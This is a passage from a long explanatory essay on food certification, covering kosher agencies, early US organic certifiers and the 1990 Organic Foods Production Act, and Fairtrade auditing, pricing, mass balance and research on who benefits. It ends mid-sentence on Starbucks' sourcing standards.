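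**The agencies' dependence on one another's work** had its hardest test in 1986, in a case the Jewish Review of Books describes. Shortly before Passover, a Star-K rabbi noticed jars of chopped herring without a Passover label in the Passover section of a Maryland supermarket. He worried that the vinegar might contain alcohol made from grain, which is forbidden during the holiday. He traced the alcohol to Sofecia, a French manufacturer, and learned that it was made from grapes. This was worse, because grape products are kosher only if Jews make them. The OK had certified the alcohol by mistake.

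Star-K, Kof-K and the OU banned vinegar certified by the OK and ordered recalls. They could not tell which batches contained the alcohol, so companies destroyed millions of dollars' worth of food. The agencies then computerized their ingredient records and set up a system to warn one another about problems.

So one agency did expose another's mistake, but only because a rabbi happened to look at a shelf. The OK's director replied that companies under his rivals' supervision had been buying the same alcohol since 1980, when nobody supervised it. The agencies could check each other's work, but they were unlikely to catch this kind of mistake because they had generally assumed that such alcohol was kosher, as it normally came from grain or a synthetic process.

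The market is also concentrated. More than 300 agencies operate in the United States, but the five largest control over 80% of the market, and the OU symbol appears on more than two-thirds of the certified items in supermarkets. The agencies' trade association, the Association of Kashrus Organizations, has no power to punish members but helps them agree on standards. After the vinegar scandal, it also discouraged agencies from soliciting one another's clients. That probably made cooperation easier, but it weakened the competition that Lytton's argument also relies on. The OU leaves local shops and restaurants to local rabbis, so the big agencies had little to do with Doheny until after the scandal there.

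About 8% of kosher consumers, or just under a million people, are religious Jews. This watchful minority phones agency hotlines when a pareve product lists milk among its ingredients or when a symbol looks counterfeit. This works well for anything printed on a package, but a shopper at the counter could not have known what was in Doheny's boxes, and many of the strict consumers in Monsey, where they were numerous, trusted Shevach.

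All five conditions fit a national brand of cake mix better than a neighborhood butcher.

### New York stops defining kosher

New York's 1915 law and its successors defined kosher by Orthodox rules. In 1996, Commack Self-Service Kosher Meats, a Long Island delicatessen and butcher under a Conservative rabbi's supervision, challenged that definition in federal court. The Second Circuit ruled in the shop's favor in 2002 because the law required state officials to apply religious doctrine and took the Orthodox side in a disagreement among Jews, as the court's later decision in *Commack Self-Service Kosher Meats, Inc. v. Hooker* (2012) recounts. All six rabbis on the state's advisory board were Orthodox.

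The legislature responded in 2004 with a law that requires disclosure and leaves the word "kosher" undefined. Under the New York State Senate's *Persons certifying as kosher; filing with department* (2014), a business that prepares and sells kosher food must post a form giving its certifier's name, education and affiliation, and the frequency of visits. The business must also keep a bound logbook that the certifier signs at each visit. Fines run up to $2,500 for a first violation and $10,000 for a third.

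Commack sued again, arguing that the new law still favored Orthodox practice and that the label was meaningless if sellers could apply any standard they liked. The appeals court upheld the law in 2012, reasoning that the state was only giving shoppers the information to decide for themselves whose word to accept.

The law therefore requires a seller to name a certifier but does not require the certifier to be reliable. The logbook records when the inspector arrives but not when he leaves, so it would not have revealed what happened at Doheny.

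The 2004 law also makes one of the few outside measures of how reliable certification is less informative. Between 2005 and 2010, New York officials inspected nearly 900 kosher food factories more than 3,700 times and found only four violations. According to the 2012 ruling, inspectors could check labels, registrations and records, but the law did not authorize them to judge whether food was kosher. The low count therefore mostly suggests that factories had their paperwork in order, although Lytton takes it as a sign that false certification is rare. In 2011, budget cuts led the state to dismiss ten of its eleven kosher inspection staff.

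The OU's own figures are also low. It certifies about half a million products a year, investigates around 500 cases of questionable use of its symbol and takes action in about 50, or one product in 10,000. These are only the cases it learned of, and Doheny shows how long a problem can go undetected. Lytton acknowledges that the evidence is not conclusive. Still, it seems very unlikely that fraud in packaged food today is close to the levels that people in the meat trade described in the 1920s, because a manufacturer would gain so little from it.

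### What the mark leaves out

Most people who buy kosher food do so for reasons the certificate does not cover. Food Safety News' *Kosher Certification* (2013), also by Lytton, cites an OU executive's estimate that half of kosher consumers buy it for "general healthfulness" and about a third believe its safety standards are better. Kosher rules are stricter about insects. They allow none, while federal rules allow small numbers of insect fragments in peanut butter and an occasional maggot in canned tomatoes. But the head of Star-K has acknowledged that kosher inspectors have no particular expertise in bacteria or safe food handling. In 2009, the OU began offering a combined kosher and food safety certificate with SGS, a commercial inspection company.

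Buyers also learn little from certification about how producers treat workers and animals. Agriprocessors, a large kosher meat producer in Postville, Iowa, was at the center of a national scandal over its labor practices, immigration violations and treatment of animals. The plant shut down after an immigration raid in 2008. Breitzer (2018), in *Industry or Holy Vocation*, argues that private certification may have helped create the conditions for the scandal. Government inspectors handled general food regulation, so rabbis could concentrate on ritual and technical questions. Stricter standards for meat also helped drive out local butchers, and production moved to Agriprocessors and a few similar companies.

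The second point is more persuasive, since a kosher inspector would not normally examine wage records under any system. Many Orthodox leaders responded that labor law was the government's job. The Conservative movement proposed a separate ethical seal, Magen Tzedek, but Orthodox critics condemned it as a back door into kosher certification. Uri L'Tzedek, an Orthodox social justice group, created its own seal for restaurants, and its founder presented the seal as a matter of morality rather than Jewish law.

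Agencies can change which slaughter practices they accept when a major buyer insists. For years, the OU endorsed alternatives to shackling and hoisting live cattle before slaughter but kept certifying meat from plants that used the method. Israel banned such meat in 2017. The following year, under pressure from Israel, the OU told its South American suppliers to switch to rotating pens.

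## Organic farms and their first certifiers, 1971 to 1990

Kosher certifiers enforced centuries-old rules, but the first organic certifiers, in the 1970s, had to write their own because farmers who called their crops organic did not agree on what the word required.

### What "organic" meant before the law defined it

Farming without manufactured chemicals first attracted advocates in England and Switzerland in the 1920s. The word "organic" caught on in the United States after 1942, largely through the publisher J.I. Rodale. Organic farmers shared a belief in working with nature, which meant building up the soil with manure and compost and avoiding synthetic fertilizers and pesticides. Beyond that, they varied so much that the sociologist Suzanne Peters could not identify them by their methods. Each farmer picked from a range of non-chemical techniques, she explains in *The Land in Trust*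 (1979), and some preferred to call themselves biological or ecological farmers. Nobody had a good estimate of how many there were.

A shopper therefore had to guess both what the farmer had done and what "organic" covered. In 1989 Mother Earth News, a magazine for small farmers and gardeners, was still asking whether a crop was organic if the farmer had sprayed the field a year earlier, or if pesticide had drifted over from next door.

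Many shoppers wanted food without pesticides, and laboratory tests could help identify it. In the late 1980s, supermarkets began selling produce that a company called NutriClean had tested and found to have no detectable residue. But its president conceded that the company's growers might use pesticides, whereas organic farmers made a claim about how they treated the land.

### Farmers inspecting farmers in California

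Rodale's magazine, *Organic Gardening and Farming*, started the country's first organic certification program in California in 1971. In February 1973 it told its 90 farmers that it was giving up the program. One of them recalls in McGarry's *Organic Pioneers Reflect on 40 Years of CCOF* (2013) that the task had proved too much for the magazine. Fifty-four of the farmers carried on as California Certified Organic Farmers (CCOF).

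Six of them founded the group at Barney Bricmont's kitchen table in Santa Cruz, according to the UC Santa Cruz Library, and Bricmont ran it from his home for the next 12 years. Its standards were 13 rules that fit on the back cover of a newsletter. Volunteers inspected one another's farms. One of them, Grant Brians, had started farming at 14 and couldn't inspect farms until he got his driver's license. He estimates that he spent at least a third of his time on these visits giving advice.

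The inspectors' advice was useful to the farmers, most of whom had no other source of it. It also meant that an inspector might return the next year to judge the results of his own suggestions.

At first, growers often had little reason to pass off ordinary crops as organic. Brians regularly sold organic crops as ordinary ones because his customers would have paid less for organic. However, Bob Scowcroft, who later ran CCOF, remembers farmers who disliked hippies but were happy to sell to them at twice the usual price.

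CCOF hired its first employee, Mark Lipson, in 1985. He had come to Bricmont's house to get his farm certified and left with a job, according to Modern Farmer's *How Has Organic Certification Stood Up to the Test of Time* (2015). In 1987 the group published its first certification handbook and trained inspectors for the first time. It also hired Scowcroft, an environmental campaigner, as executive director.

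Scowcroft and Reti's *Bob Scowcroft* (2010), an oral history, describes what Scowcroft found at CCOF. The staff had gone three months without pay, and the group had never filed a federal tax return. A $10,000 gift from the Grateful Dead, a rock band, covered the wages. CCOF charged growers half a percent of their certified sales, so it paid for a year or two of inspections before a new farm brought it any money. Only about 90 of its 180 members were farming, and some of the others had enrolled woodland.

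In an early test of CCOF's authority, a respected family who had farmed without chemicals since the late 1940s saw no reason to pay its fee. The group voted very narrowly to decertify them, though they may have left first, and several members quit in protest. The dispute showed that CCOF would enforce its rules against popular members, at least when its income was at stake.

### "Scout's honor" in Maine

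The Maine Organic Farmers and Gardeners Association (MOFGA) certified 27 farms in 1972 and 47 in 1973. Applicants filled in a questionnaire, and someone from the association came to take a soil sample. Farmers renewing their certificates needed at least 4% organic matter in the soil of their vegetable plots, while new applicants with less had to show that they were working to raise it.

The sample was a fair check on whether a farmer had looked after the soil, but it was less useful for detecting whether he had sprayed his crops, and the association took his word on that. *The Early Days of Organic Certification at MOFGA* (King, 2021) reports that this was nevertheless the most sophisticated scheme in the country at the time. It lasted for more than a decade, and by 1985 only 14 farms belonged to it.

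Jim Gerritsen, a farmer from potato country who sat on the certification committee, used to say that "scout's honor" certification was a thing of the past. Organic food had begun to sell at a premium, and some people were selling food as organic without knowing what the word meant. Members wanted something they could show customers, and in the mid-1990s the association began inspecting every farm once a year.

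Even then, the committee was mostly farmers who knew the applicants. One member, Jason Kafka, remembers "kind of a self-policing" among people who were all organic purists anyway. For a time the committee met once a year at the home of Rob Johnston, whose seed company had a farm that the association had certified.

Schemes like these fall between a seller's own declaration and third-party certification. The inspector had no stake in the farm he was visiting, but he grew similar crops and sold them under the same label. He had reason to be strict, because a scandal on one farm would hurt all of them, but also reason to be lenient, because the farmer he was inspecting might later inspect him. The evidence that inspectors were usually strict comes mostly from members' memories. That claim is plausible for a few dozen farms whose owners knew each other, but it would be much less so for several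 hundred strangers.

### State laws without inspectors

The lawyer Gordon Bones wrote in *State and Federal Organic Food Certification Laws* (1992) that Oregon passed the first organic labeling law in 1973. Scowcroft considers Oregon's rules only a regulation and California's 1979 law the first.

The California law defined which materials a grower could use and required organic labels to cite it. It also gave anyone the right to find out how a food had been grown and to trace it from the shop back to the farm. This in effect left the inspecting to customers, who could complain to the state health department, but the law provided no money for enforcement. The agriculture department had wanted no involvement with organic food. Many organic farmers didn't want the department involved either, because they thought it had ignored their complaints about drifting pesticides.

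Environmental groups were not keen either. Scowcroft was working for Friends of the Earth, whose leaders at first thought the bill too radical to support. Joan Gussow, a nutrition professor at Columbia University, changed their minds with a four-page letter. She had found no evidence that organic food was more nutritious, but she argued that a legal definition would help the market grow and so reduce pesticide use.

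Other states also planned to spend little. When Alaska considered an organic bill in 1989, officials assumed that compliance would be entirely voluntary, planned to act only on complaints, and estimated the cost at zero in a note to the Alaska Legislature (1989).

Texas and Washington went further and began certifying farms themselves in 1988. The Texas program also covered processors, distributors and shops. But it was optional, and farmers could still sell uncertified crops as organic if they did not use the state's symbol. By 1989, more than 40 private and state groups were certifying farms under differing standards. By Bones's count, 28 states had no organic law in the early 1990s.

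### The carrot case of 1988

The first public dispute over carrots falsely sold as organic came in 1984, when Stuart Fishman of Rainbow Grocery, a San Francisco food store, and a few other retailers accused a supplier of fraud. Distributors answered that there was no enforcement and that their customers wanted carrots. In Real Organic Project's 2025 interview *Bob Scowcroft*, Scowcroft recalls that a trade magazine wrote about the dispute and some buyers backed away, but nobody ever settled it.

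In the spring of 1988 the market was again full of carrots sold as organic, when there should have been hardly any. The only organic grower big enough to supply most of the market was between crops for about two months. The trade was small enough for people to know this, and they had carried out a rough quantity audit, which compares the amount sold under a label with the amount growers could have produced.

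The carrots came from Pacific Organics, a packing company in Rainbow, in northern San Diego County. Its owner, Carroll McNab, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Dubious Roots*, that they were organic because his farmers said so. He interviewed each grower once a year about their farming methods.

Accounts differ on who supplied the proof. The Los Angeles Times that same week named Claris Ritter, who worked for a larger organic distributor, Albert's Organics, and edited its newsletter. A shopkeeper had complained to her that his carrots did not look right. She visited Pacific Organics unannounced and found discarded bags from Mike Yurosek & Son, a big California grower that did not grow organic carrots. A Yurosek spokesman said the firm sold nothing to Pacific Organics and that he had no idea how the bags got there.

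Scowcroft says a woman at a distributor got a tour of the packing house by pretending to be writing a newsletter story. In the oral history, she photographed trucks unloading Mexican carrots and workers putting them into organic bags. But in *From the organic history book* (Scowcroft, 2015), he describes photographs of empty bags on the floor and says he has never named the person who gave him the pictures. In the 2025 interview, he says she let him give her name to a newspaper reporter in confidence. Mother Earth News wrote in 1989 that someone from a rival company had "infiltrated" the packer and photographed the repacking.

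Ritter fits Scowcroft's description, and all of this may come from one visit, but none of the accounts identifies her as the photographer. They agree that the evidence came from a competitor's employee. As with Doheny's meat in Los Angeles, a rival had a motive to look and knew enough to recognize what she saw.

The state's role is also disputed. Scowcroft remembers officials who were sure the carrots were bogus but insisted the law did not require them to act. CCOF's board voted roughly ten to six to hire a lawyer and threaten to sue. Some members feared that exposing the fraud would convince the public that everyone in the trade cheated. Scowcroft then took the photographs to the *San Jose Mercury News*, which put the story on its front page.

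The Los Angeles Times gives a shorter sequence, in which CCOF called the health department after Ritter's visit and an investigator arrived within about a week. The newspaper is probably more reliable about that week, but there might have been earlier refusals that a reporter arriving late did not hear about.

According to Scowcroft, a local inspector who knew nothing about organic farming first cleared the packer in a handwritten note. The state then sent someone else, who found the fraud and fined the owner. The packer had gone out of business by July 1989, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Growers Reap Benefits of Move to Organic Farming*. Scowcroft also recalls officials warning that they had no budget to do this again.

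Some organic advocates took the case as proof that the industry could police itself. Mother Earth News was more cautious, suggesting that certifiers were good at watching their own members and might catch an occasional outsider. The company had never applied for CCOF certification, so CCOF had no certificate to withdraw. CCOF needed help from the press and a state agency, and it got the agency's help only after a good deal of trouble.

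### The Alar scare

In February 1989 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, published a report on cancer-causing pesticides in children's food. The television program *60 Minutes* focused on one of the chemicals, Alar, which growers used to control the ripening of apples. Federal officials told a Senate subcommittee that eating the apples posed no imminent risk, but many shoppers were already alarmed.

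The actress Meryl Streep, who was campaigning against Alar, then appeared on Phil Donahue's talk show. Donahue asked her what people should do, and she recommended organic food. CCOF's office had one telephone, and Scowcroft claims that it broke from overuse.

By Scowcroft's 2015 account, CCOF grew from about 170 growers to almost 800 grower applicants over 18 months. CCOF's timeline, *Our History*, reports growth from 300 to 800 organic growers in 1989. Both accounts can be right if membership had already risen to 300 before the scare, as Scowcroft says elsewhere. However, many of the 800 were applicants who had not yet passed an inspection. Mother Earth News reported that the group had 500 growers in 1989.

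The newcomers included some of the largest farms in California. Jack Pandol, whose family company farmed about 4,000 acres, had thought of organic as something for "the hippie grower with a few acres." In 1989 he had 120 acres of organic grapes and planned to add 400 more. Over 150 CCOF members were now conventional farmers who had set aside part of their land for organic crops. Organic produce cost about 25% more on average, partly because it cost more to grow.

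A farm that grows the same crop organically and conventionally can pass off its conventional produce as organic without buying any from elsewhere. Inspectors now had to check boundaries and harvest records on large farms run by people they had never met, and self-policing like Maine's did not help with that.

Bones reported in 1992 that supermarket demand for fresh organic produce had dropped considerably since the scare, because organic growers could not supply enough good produce at a reasonable price. Demand for processed organic food kept rising. By then, the scare had helped to get two laws passed.

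### Who wanted a federal law

Certified farmers wanted penalties for cheats because they were paying fees and opening their records while, as Scowcroft told Modern Farmer, the seller next to them could call anything organic and nobody could stop him.

Organic farmers also wanted to sell across state lines. California required one year without prohibited chemicals before a crop could count as organic, while Oregon and Washington required three, and Oregon was starting to object to California produce. Certifiers from the three states formed the Western Alliance of Certification Organizations (WACO) and agreed to aim for three years everywhere. Small differences in wording also kept Vermont farmers out of other markets.

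Another motive was fear that someone else would define "organic". Wyche Fowler, a Georgia senator, had twice introduced a bill that would have left the definition to the secretary of agriculture, and a big produce trade association had set up its own task force on the subject. Scowcroft told the University of Vermont that the eventual act was a farmer-driven law against fraud. Bones thinks the mainstream food trade may have done more to drive it, and that organic groups took the lead to keep their influence. Scowcroft was closer to events, but he was also describing his own side. Lipson's warning at the time that "bigger and stronger players" were about to climb on the bandwagon supports Bones's view.

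According to UC Santa Cruz, Lipson approached Kathleen Merrigan, a junior aide on the Senate Agriculture Committee, in 1989. She took the idea to the committee's chairman, Patrick Leahy of Vermont, and worked on a draft with Lipson and farmers from around the country. The Senate held one hearing, in a side room with three or four witnesses, and the House held none. Peter DeFazio, an Oregon congressman whom organic activists had known since he was an aide, added the measure to the 1990 farm bill as an amendment.

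California passed its own new law that year after a 20-month campaign by CCOF. Registration fees paid for enforcement, but certification stayed voluntary, and registering did not involve an inspection.

### What the 1990 act required

The federal act went further by making certification compulsory for most of the trade. Under the text in GPO's *Organic Foods Production Act of 1990* (1990), a farm that wanted to sell crops as organic had to:

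- avoid synthetic chemicals, apart from those on a national list of exceptions
- keep prohibited substances off the land for three years before the harvest
- agree on a written plan with a certifier, covering matters such as crop rotation and manure
- keep records for five years of what it applied to its fields
- accept an inspection at least once a year.

Companies that processed, packed or stored organic food needed certificates too, so a packing house like Pacific Organics could no longer rely on its growers' word. Certifiers had to test some products for residues. Because pesticides can drift, a positive result did not prove that the farmer had used the chemical, but the authorities had to investigate and could require him to prove that he had not. The act still relied partly on self-declaration, since every farm also had to declare each year that it had complied.

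Certifiers needed accreditation from the secretary of agriculture and had to renew it at least every five years. They could not inspect a business in which they had a commercial interest, accept gifts, or sell advice separately. This ended inspections like those of Grant Brians. A Maine farmer recalls that inspectors could no longer give advice under the federal rules. CCOF had to move certification into a separate company that its certified members did not run.

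Farmers kept some influence over the standard. They held four of the 15 seats on a new National Organic Standards Board, and food handlers held two. The rest went to environmentalists, consumer representatives, a retailer, a scientist and a certifier. The secretary could not allow a synthetic substance that the board had not proposed.

The act exempted from certification anyone who sold no more than $5,000 worth of farm products a year and shops that sold organic food without processing it. California's grocers had won the same exemption for shops by arguing that the paperwork would lead many of them to stop stocking organic food. Makers of foods with only some organic ingredients could, with the secretary's permission, use the word "organic" to describe those ingredients.

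Anyone who knowingly sold food falsely as organic faced a civil penalty of up to $10,000. At the 25% premium of 1989, a cheat would earn that much extra on $50,000 of sales, because the same goods would have sold for $40,000 as ordinary produce. Scowcroft guessed that Pacific Organics had shipped at least hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of carrots. A single fine would not have deterred a business of that size, but a cheat could also lose the right to certification for five years, and lying to a certifier became a federal crime.

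Congress required anyone using the organic label after October 1, 1993, to follow the act, but the Department of Agriculture did not put its detailed rules into effect until 2002.

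## Fair trade labels, 1946 to 2025

Fair trade means buying goods, mostly from poorer countries, on terms that should leave the producer better off than the ordinary market would. Fair trade claims are harder to check than organic ones, for which an inspector can visit the field. They concern money paid to a farmer on another continent, and buyers can't taste the difference in the coffee. For about forty years, sellers backed these claims only with their own reputation.

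### Shops that vouched for themselves

In 1946 Edna Ruth Byler, a Mennonite from Pennsylvania, began selling embroidery by Puerto Rican women to people she knew. Charities in the United States and Britain also sold handicrafts by German refugees and other poor groups. In the second half of the 1960s, activists set up their own importing organizations and a network of "world shops" that sold goods from developing countries and taught customers about unjust trade (van Dam 2015, *The Limits of a Success Story*).

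Some of these activists cared more about explaining trade to people than selling products. In 1975 Dutch world shop groups displayed cane sugar next to beet sugar so they could talk to shoppers about European tariffs, and did not intend to sell any. The Swiss importer OS3 took only products that could illustrate how world trade worked, which put off potential partners who wanted to sell as much as possible for the producers.

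Customers had good reason to trust such a shop without an inspector. Its volunteers made no profit from a false claim, and because it sold little else, a scandal could have forced it to close. But this trust covered only what a few committed people sold in their own shops, and most shoppers bought their coffee elsewhere.

### A label any company could earn

A supermarket could not vouch for fair trade coffee in the same way, because it bought nearly everything else on ordinary terms. Each packet therefore needed its own guarantee from someone shoppers had more reason to trust.

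Frans van der Hoff, a priest who worked with small coffee farmers in Mexico, and Nico Roozen, who worked for a Dutch church-based development organization, created a label for coffee. Any company could use it if it bought its beans on fair trade terms. They launched the label in the Netherlands in 1988 and called it Max Havelaar, after a fictional character who opposed the exploitation of coffee pickers in the Dutch colonies. According to the European branch of the World Fair Trade Organization, labeled coffee had almost 3% of the market within a year.

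Kosher agencies and organic farmers had wanted marks partly to shut out impostors. The founders of Max Havelaar mainly wanted to sell more coffee, so they were willing to deal with companies that many activists regarded as the enemy.

The older approach continued in world shops, and in 2004 the World Fair Trade Organization introduced a mark for organizations that meet its standards in everything they do, rather than for single products. For this and other reasons, van Dam warns against treating 1988 as a sudden break. The National Consumers League, an American campaign group, had put good employers on a "white list" around 1900, and Dutch activists had used newspapers, radio and television to reach the general public in a campaign about sugar in 1968. He is persuasive about the movement as a whole, but 1988 does look like a break in who stands behind the claim, because a company with no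 commitment to the cause could now sell fair trade coffee and be believed.

### One standard and a separate certifier

Nonprofits soon started similar labels elsewhere in Europe and in North America. In 1997 they formed an umbrella body, now called Fairtrade International, which introduced a common certification mark in 2002. Fairtrade, as one word, refers to this system, and fair trade refers to the general idea. The American member, now Fair Trade USA, left at the end of 2011 because it wanted to certify coffee from large farms as well as cooperatives.

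Fairtrade International, the umbrella body, at first both wrote the standards and checked compliance. It then moved the checking to a separate company, FLOCERT, to keep the two roles apart. *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification* (Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn, 2022) dates FLOCERT's independence to 2004, while other accounts give 2003. The separation is limited because Fairtrade International kept ownership of FLOCERT.

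Inspection had been free for farmers' organizations, but from 2004 they had to pay for their applications, first certificates and renewals. The certifier began charging the farmers it inspected at about the time it became somewhat more independent of the standard-setter.

### What an auditor does

A coffee cooperative that wants to use the label applies to FLOCERT, pays a fee and signs a contract. Under FLOCERT's *Fairtrade Assurance* (2026), the cooperative cannot sell anything as Fairtrade until an auditor has visited and it has corrected any major problems. Importers and manufacturers, however, can get a nine-month permission to trade before their first audit, once they have paid their certification fee. That audit then covers the sales they made in the meantime.

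Most visits come with plenty of notice. An earlier online edition of FLOCERT's *Fairtrade Assurance* describes how the auditor offers up to three dates and sends a letter at least two weeks ahead. On a typical visit to a producer, the auditor:

- meets the managers and explains the plan for the audit
- interviews farmers and workers without managers or board members in the room, and sees women separately from men
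- walks through fields, processing plants and warehouses
- compares a sample of contracts and invoices
- presents a list of breaches, for which the managers then propose remedies.

The auditor must ask about pay and overtime without letting managers work out who answered. The auditor may explain a rule but may not advise the cooperative on how to meet it. California's organic farmers gave each other that kind of advice when they inspected one another in the 1970s.

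An evaluator, who is sometimes the auditor, can then confirm, change or delete the findings. A certifier who was not involved earlier in the case makes the decision. If everyone takes the full time allowed, the decision on a cooperative comes about nine and a half months after the visit, though FLOCERT can suspend a certificate sooner.

Producers undergo a full audit every three years, with up to two smaller ones in between. Traders have a five-year cycle, and the smallest companies that use the mark are usually audited only once in six years. FLOCERT can also visit unannounced between scheduled audits, and refusing entry is grounds for immediate suspension.

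The fines are small, at €500 to €5,000 depending on the company's annual fee, for selling ordinary goods as Fairtrade. A trader who passed off one 40,000-pound container of ordinary coffee would save $8,000 on the premium of 20 cents per pound alone. Suspension is fairly mild too, because a suspended company must still fulfill its existing contracts and may sign new ones with recent partners for up to half of the previous year's volume. Decertification is the serious threat because it ends all of a company's Fairtrade business at once. It would hurt a cooperative that depends on the label far more than a manufacturer with one Fairtrade product among hundreds.

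### The minimum price and the premium

Buyers of Fairtrade coffee pay a price for the coffee plus a premium. The price is the market price or the Fairtrade minimum, whichever is higher. The minimum is meant to cover the average cost of growing the coffee sustainably. The premium is a fixed sum on top of the price (Fairtrade International, 2026). It goes into a fund, and the producers decide democratically how to spend it.

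On December 1, 2026, Fairtrade International raised the minimum price for washed arabica, which makes up more than 80% of Fairtrade coffee sales, from $1.80 to $2.00 a pound. The premium stayed at 20 cents. The table shows what a buyer would owe for 10,000 pounds at three market prices. The first two prices are invented, and the third is close to the March 2026 average for "Other Milds", a group of mostly washed arabicas, in the International Coffee Organization's *Coffee Market Report* (2026).

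| Market price per pound | Price the buyer pays | Premium | Total for 10,000 pounds | Gain over an ordinary sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $22,000 | $7,000 |
| $2.50 | $2.50 | $0.20 | $27,000 | $2,000 |
| $3.34 | $3.34 | $0.20 | $35,400 | $2,000 |

In the first row, $5,000 of the gain comes from the minimum price and $2,000 from the premium. The minimum makes no difference in the other two rows, so in a year like 2026 it works as insurance against a slump. Certified organic coffee earns a supplement of 40 cents a pound, according to a 2026 price brief from Fairtrade International, and that would bring the total in the first row to $26,000.

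Cooperatives have spent the premium on schools, clinics, scholarships and better farming. One in Costa Rica hired a full-time agricultural technician. In 2011 Fairtrade began requiring coffee producers to spend 5 cents of the 20-cent premium on quality or productivity.

### Mass balance

Traders must normally keep Fairtrade goods separate from other goods, from the farm to the shop. For cocoa, cane sugar, fruit juice and tea, Fairtrade International's *Fairtrade Trader Standard* (2024) allows mass balance, which lets traders mix certified and uncertified goods as long as the volume they sell as Fairtrade does not exceed the volume they bought as Fairtrade, after allowing for processing losses.

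Suppose a factory buys 100 tonnes of Fairtrade cocoa beans and 400 tonnes of ordinary beans and grinds them together. Processing removes a fifth of the weight, so the 500 tonnes of beans yield 400 tonnes of cocoa. The Fairtrade beans account for 80 of those tonnes, so the factory may sell 80 tonnes under the label. Labeled and unlabeled cocoa come from the same vat, and both are about one-fifth Fairtrade.

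If the factory sells 90 tonnes under the label, it has sold 10 tonnes too many, the equivalent of 12.5 tonnes of beans. FLOCERT may then give it up to a year to buy another 12.5 tonnes of Fairtrade beans and sell the cocoa from them without the label.

To prevent abuse, the standard also requires the factory to buy the Fairtrade beans before it sells the labeled cocoa. The beans must be of the same kind and quality, so a company can't buy cheap standard-grade beans and use them to label fine-flavored cocoa. Normally the Fairtrade beans have to reach the factory that makes the labeled product. Cocoa and sugar companies can get permission to match Fairtrade purchases to labeled sales across a group of factories, in which case a labeled product may contain no Fairtrade ingredient at all. Fairtrade International planned to phase out this group option, but it postponed the deadline in 2017 and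 dropped it in 2018.

Fairtrade International's *Traceability in Fairtrade supply chains* defends mass balance as a help to farmers. Mills, factories and shippers routinely mix batches of these four products, and keeping small certified batches apart would cost so much that farmers would sell less on Fairtrade terms. This defense is reasonable if the label is meant to get money to farmers, since they receive the same payment wherever their beans end up. It is weaker if the label is meant to describe the product. The consumer group Which? (2020) explained to shoppers that the label won't always represent what's in the packet. Companies that use mass balance have to add a disclaimer, but it only helps shoppers who notice and understand it.

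The rule also changes what an auditor has to check. Under mass balance, the claim is about quantities bought and sold, so an auditor can check it from the accounts without having to tell Fairtrade sugar from ordinary sugar, which no laboratory could do. FLOCERT may renew the certificate of a trader that uses mass balance without a visit. The weak point is false paperwork, but certified companies have to report their Fairtrade purchases and sales on a shared online platform and verify them there, so a trader who invented a purchase would probably need a supplier's cooperation.

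### Did farmers and workers earn more?

An auditor can establish that a buyer paid the minimum price and the premium. It is harder to establish whether this made anyone better off, because certified farmers may differ from their neighbors in other ways. Cooperatives in Costa Rica told Dragusanu and colleagues that producers often turned to fair trade when they had trouble selling their coffee otherwise. A simple comparison with uncertified farms could therefore show no benefit even if the label helped.

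The researchers got around this by following all 329 of the country's coffee mills from 1999 to 2014 and comparing each mill with itself over time. The minimum price matters only when the market price falls below it, so if certification helps, certified mills should do better than the others in years of low prices. In those years, certified mills sold at higher prices, earned more and were less likely to close.

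The gains were much smaller than the rules would suggest. For every cent the Fairtrade price exceeded the ordinary price, certified mills earned on average only 0.11 cents more per pound. This implies they sold about 11% of their eligible coffee as Fairtrade and had to sell the rest on ordinary terms. At that rate, a cooperative with 10,000 pounds to sell when the market price is $1.50 would gain about $770, not the $7,000 in the table above.

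De Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015), summarized by Dragusanu and colleagues, found a similar gap among Guatemalan cooperatives. Between 2001 and 2004, farmers could in principle have earned about 60 cents a pound extra, but they received about 10. From 1997 to 2009, the average was 4.4 cents. When the label pays well, more cooperatives join and compete for the same buyers, and certification costs take up much of what is left.

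Dragusanu and colleagues used annual household surveys from 2001 to 2009 to see who received the money. They compared incomes in each district as the share of its coffee exports from certified producers rose and fell. The table shows the estimated effect of going from no certified exports to the average level.

| Group | Share of people working in coffee | Change in income |
|---|---|---|
| Farm owners and other skilled growers | 33% | 2.2% higher |
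| Pickers and other unskilled workers | 61% | no detectable change |
| Intermediaries, who transport, store and sell coffee | 6% | 2.6% lower |

Intermediaries had earned about 40% more than farm owners, so certification narrowed that gap. But the researchers detected no gain for the poorest and largest group. Children's schooling did not improve either, although Costa Rican cooperatives often spend the premium on schools and scholarships. The only change in schooling was a fall of 7.3 percentage points in high school enrollment among intermediaries' children. These are short-term effects, and the study could not measure slower benefits such as steadier relationships with buyers.

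Smaller studies of workers mostly agree, according to the same authors:

- In Nicaragua, Valkila and Nygren (2009) interviewed 94 farm owners and 64 hired workers from 11 cooperatives. The farmers received higher prices, but the workers still earned the minimum wage.
- In Oaxaca, Mexico, Jaffee (2009) compared 26 certified farms with 25 conventional ones. Certified farmers sold their coffee for 130% more and paid their workers 7% more.
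- Cramer and colleagues (2017) found no wage advantage for workers on Fairtrade production at three sites in Uganda and three in Ethiopia.

These three studies separate the effect of certification from other differences between farms less well than the Costa Rican study does, but their wage results all go in the same direction.

This can happen without any cheating. The minimum price goes to a farmers' organization, whose members hire the pickers. The Fairtrade standard for plantations requires at least the regional minimum wage, which the law may already require. An auditor can therefore find every invoice and payslip in order even where the pickers earn no more than they did before. A shopper who buys the coffee to help the pickers is relying on a benefit that the certificate doesn't cover.

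Van Dam argues that studies measuring fair trade by its effect on incomes sidestep the moral question of how trading partners ought to treat each other. For example, someone could believe that coffee buyers owe farmers a price that covers their costs, whatever this does to average incomes in the district. This is a fair point about trade in general, but Fairtrade's stated goal is to improve the lives of farmers and workers, so it is also fair to ask whether it achieves this.

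### Starbucks and Cadbury

Once shoppers knew what fair trade was, large companies could make the claim without the label. Some wrote standards under their own names.

Starbucks introduced its coffee-buying standards, C.A.F.E. Practices, in 2004, with help from the environmental group Conservation International. Outside firms inspect the farms, and SCS Global Services, a certification company, oversees the inspectors. A practical reason for Starbucks to have its own standard was that Fairtrade certifies coffee only from organizations of small farmers, and Starbucks also bought from large estates. By 2015 Starbucks reported that 99% of its coffee was ethically sourced. Critics object that the standard sets no minimum price. In January 2024 the National Consumers League, which had drawn up the white list a century earlier, sued Starbucks over its ethical sourcing claims, citing reports of labor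 abuses on farms that supplied the company.

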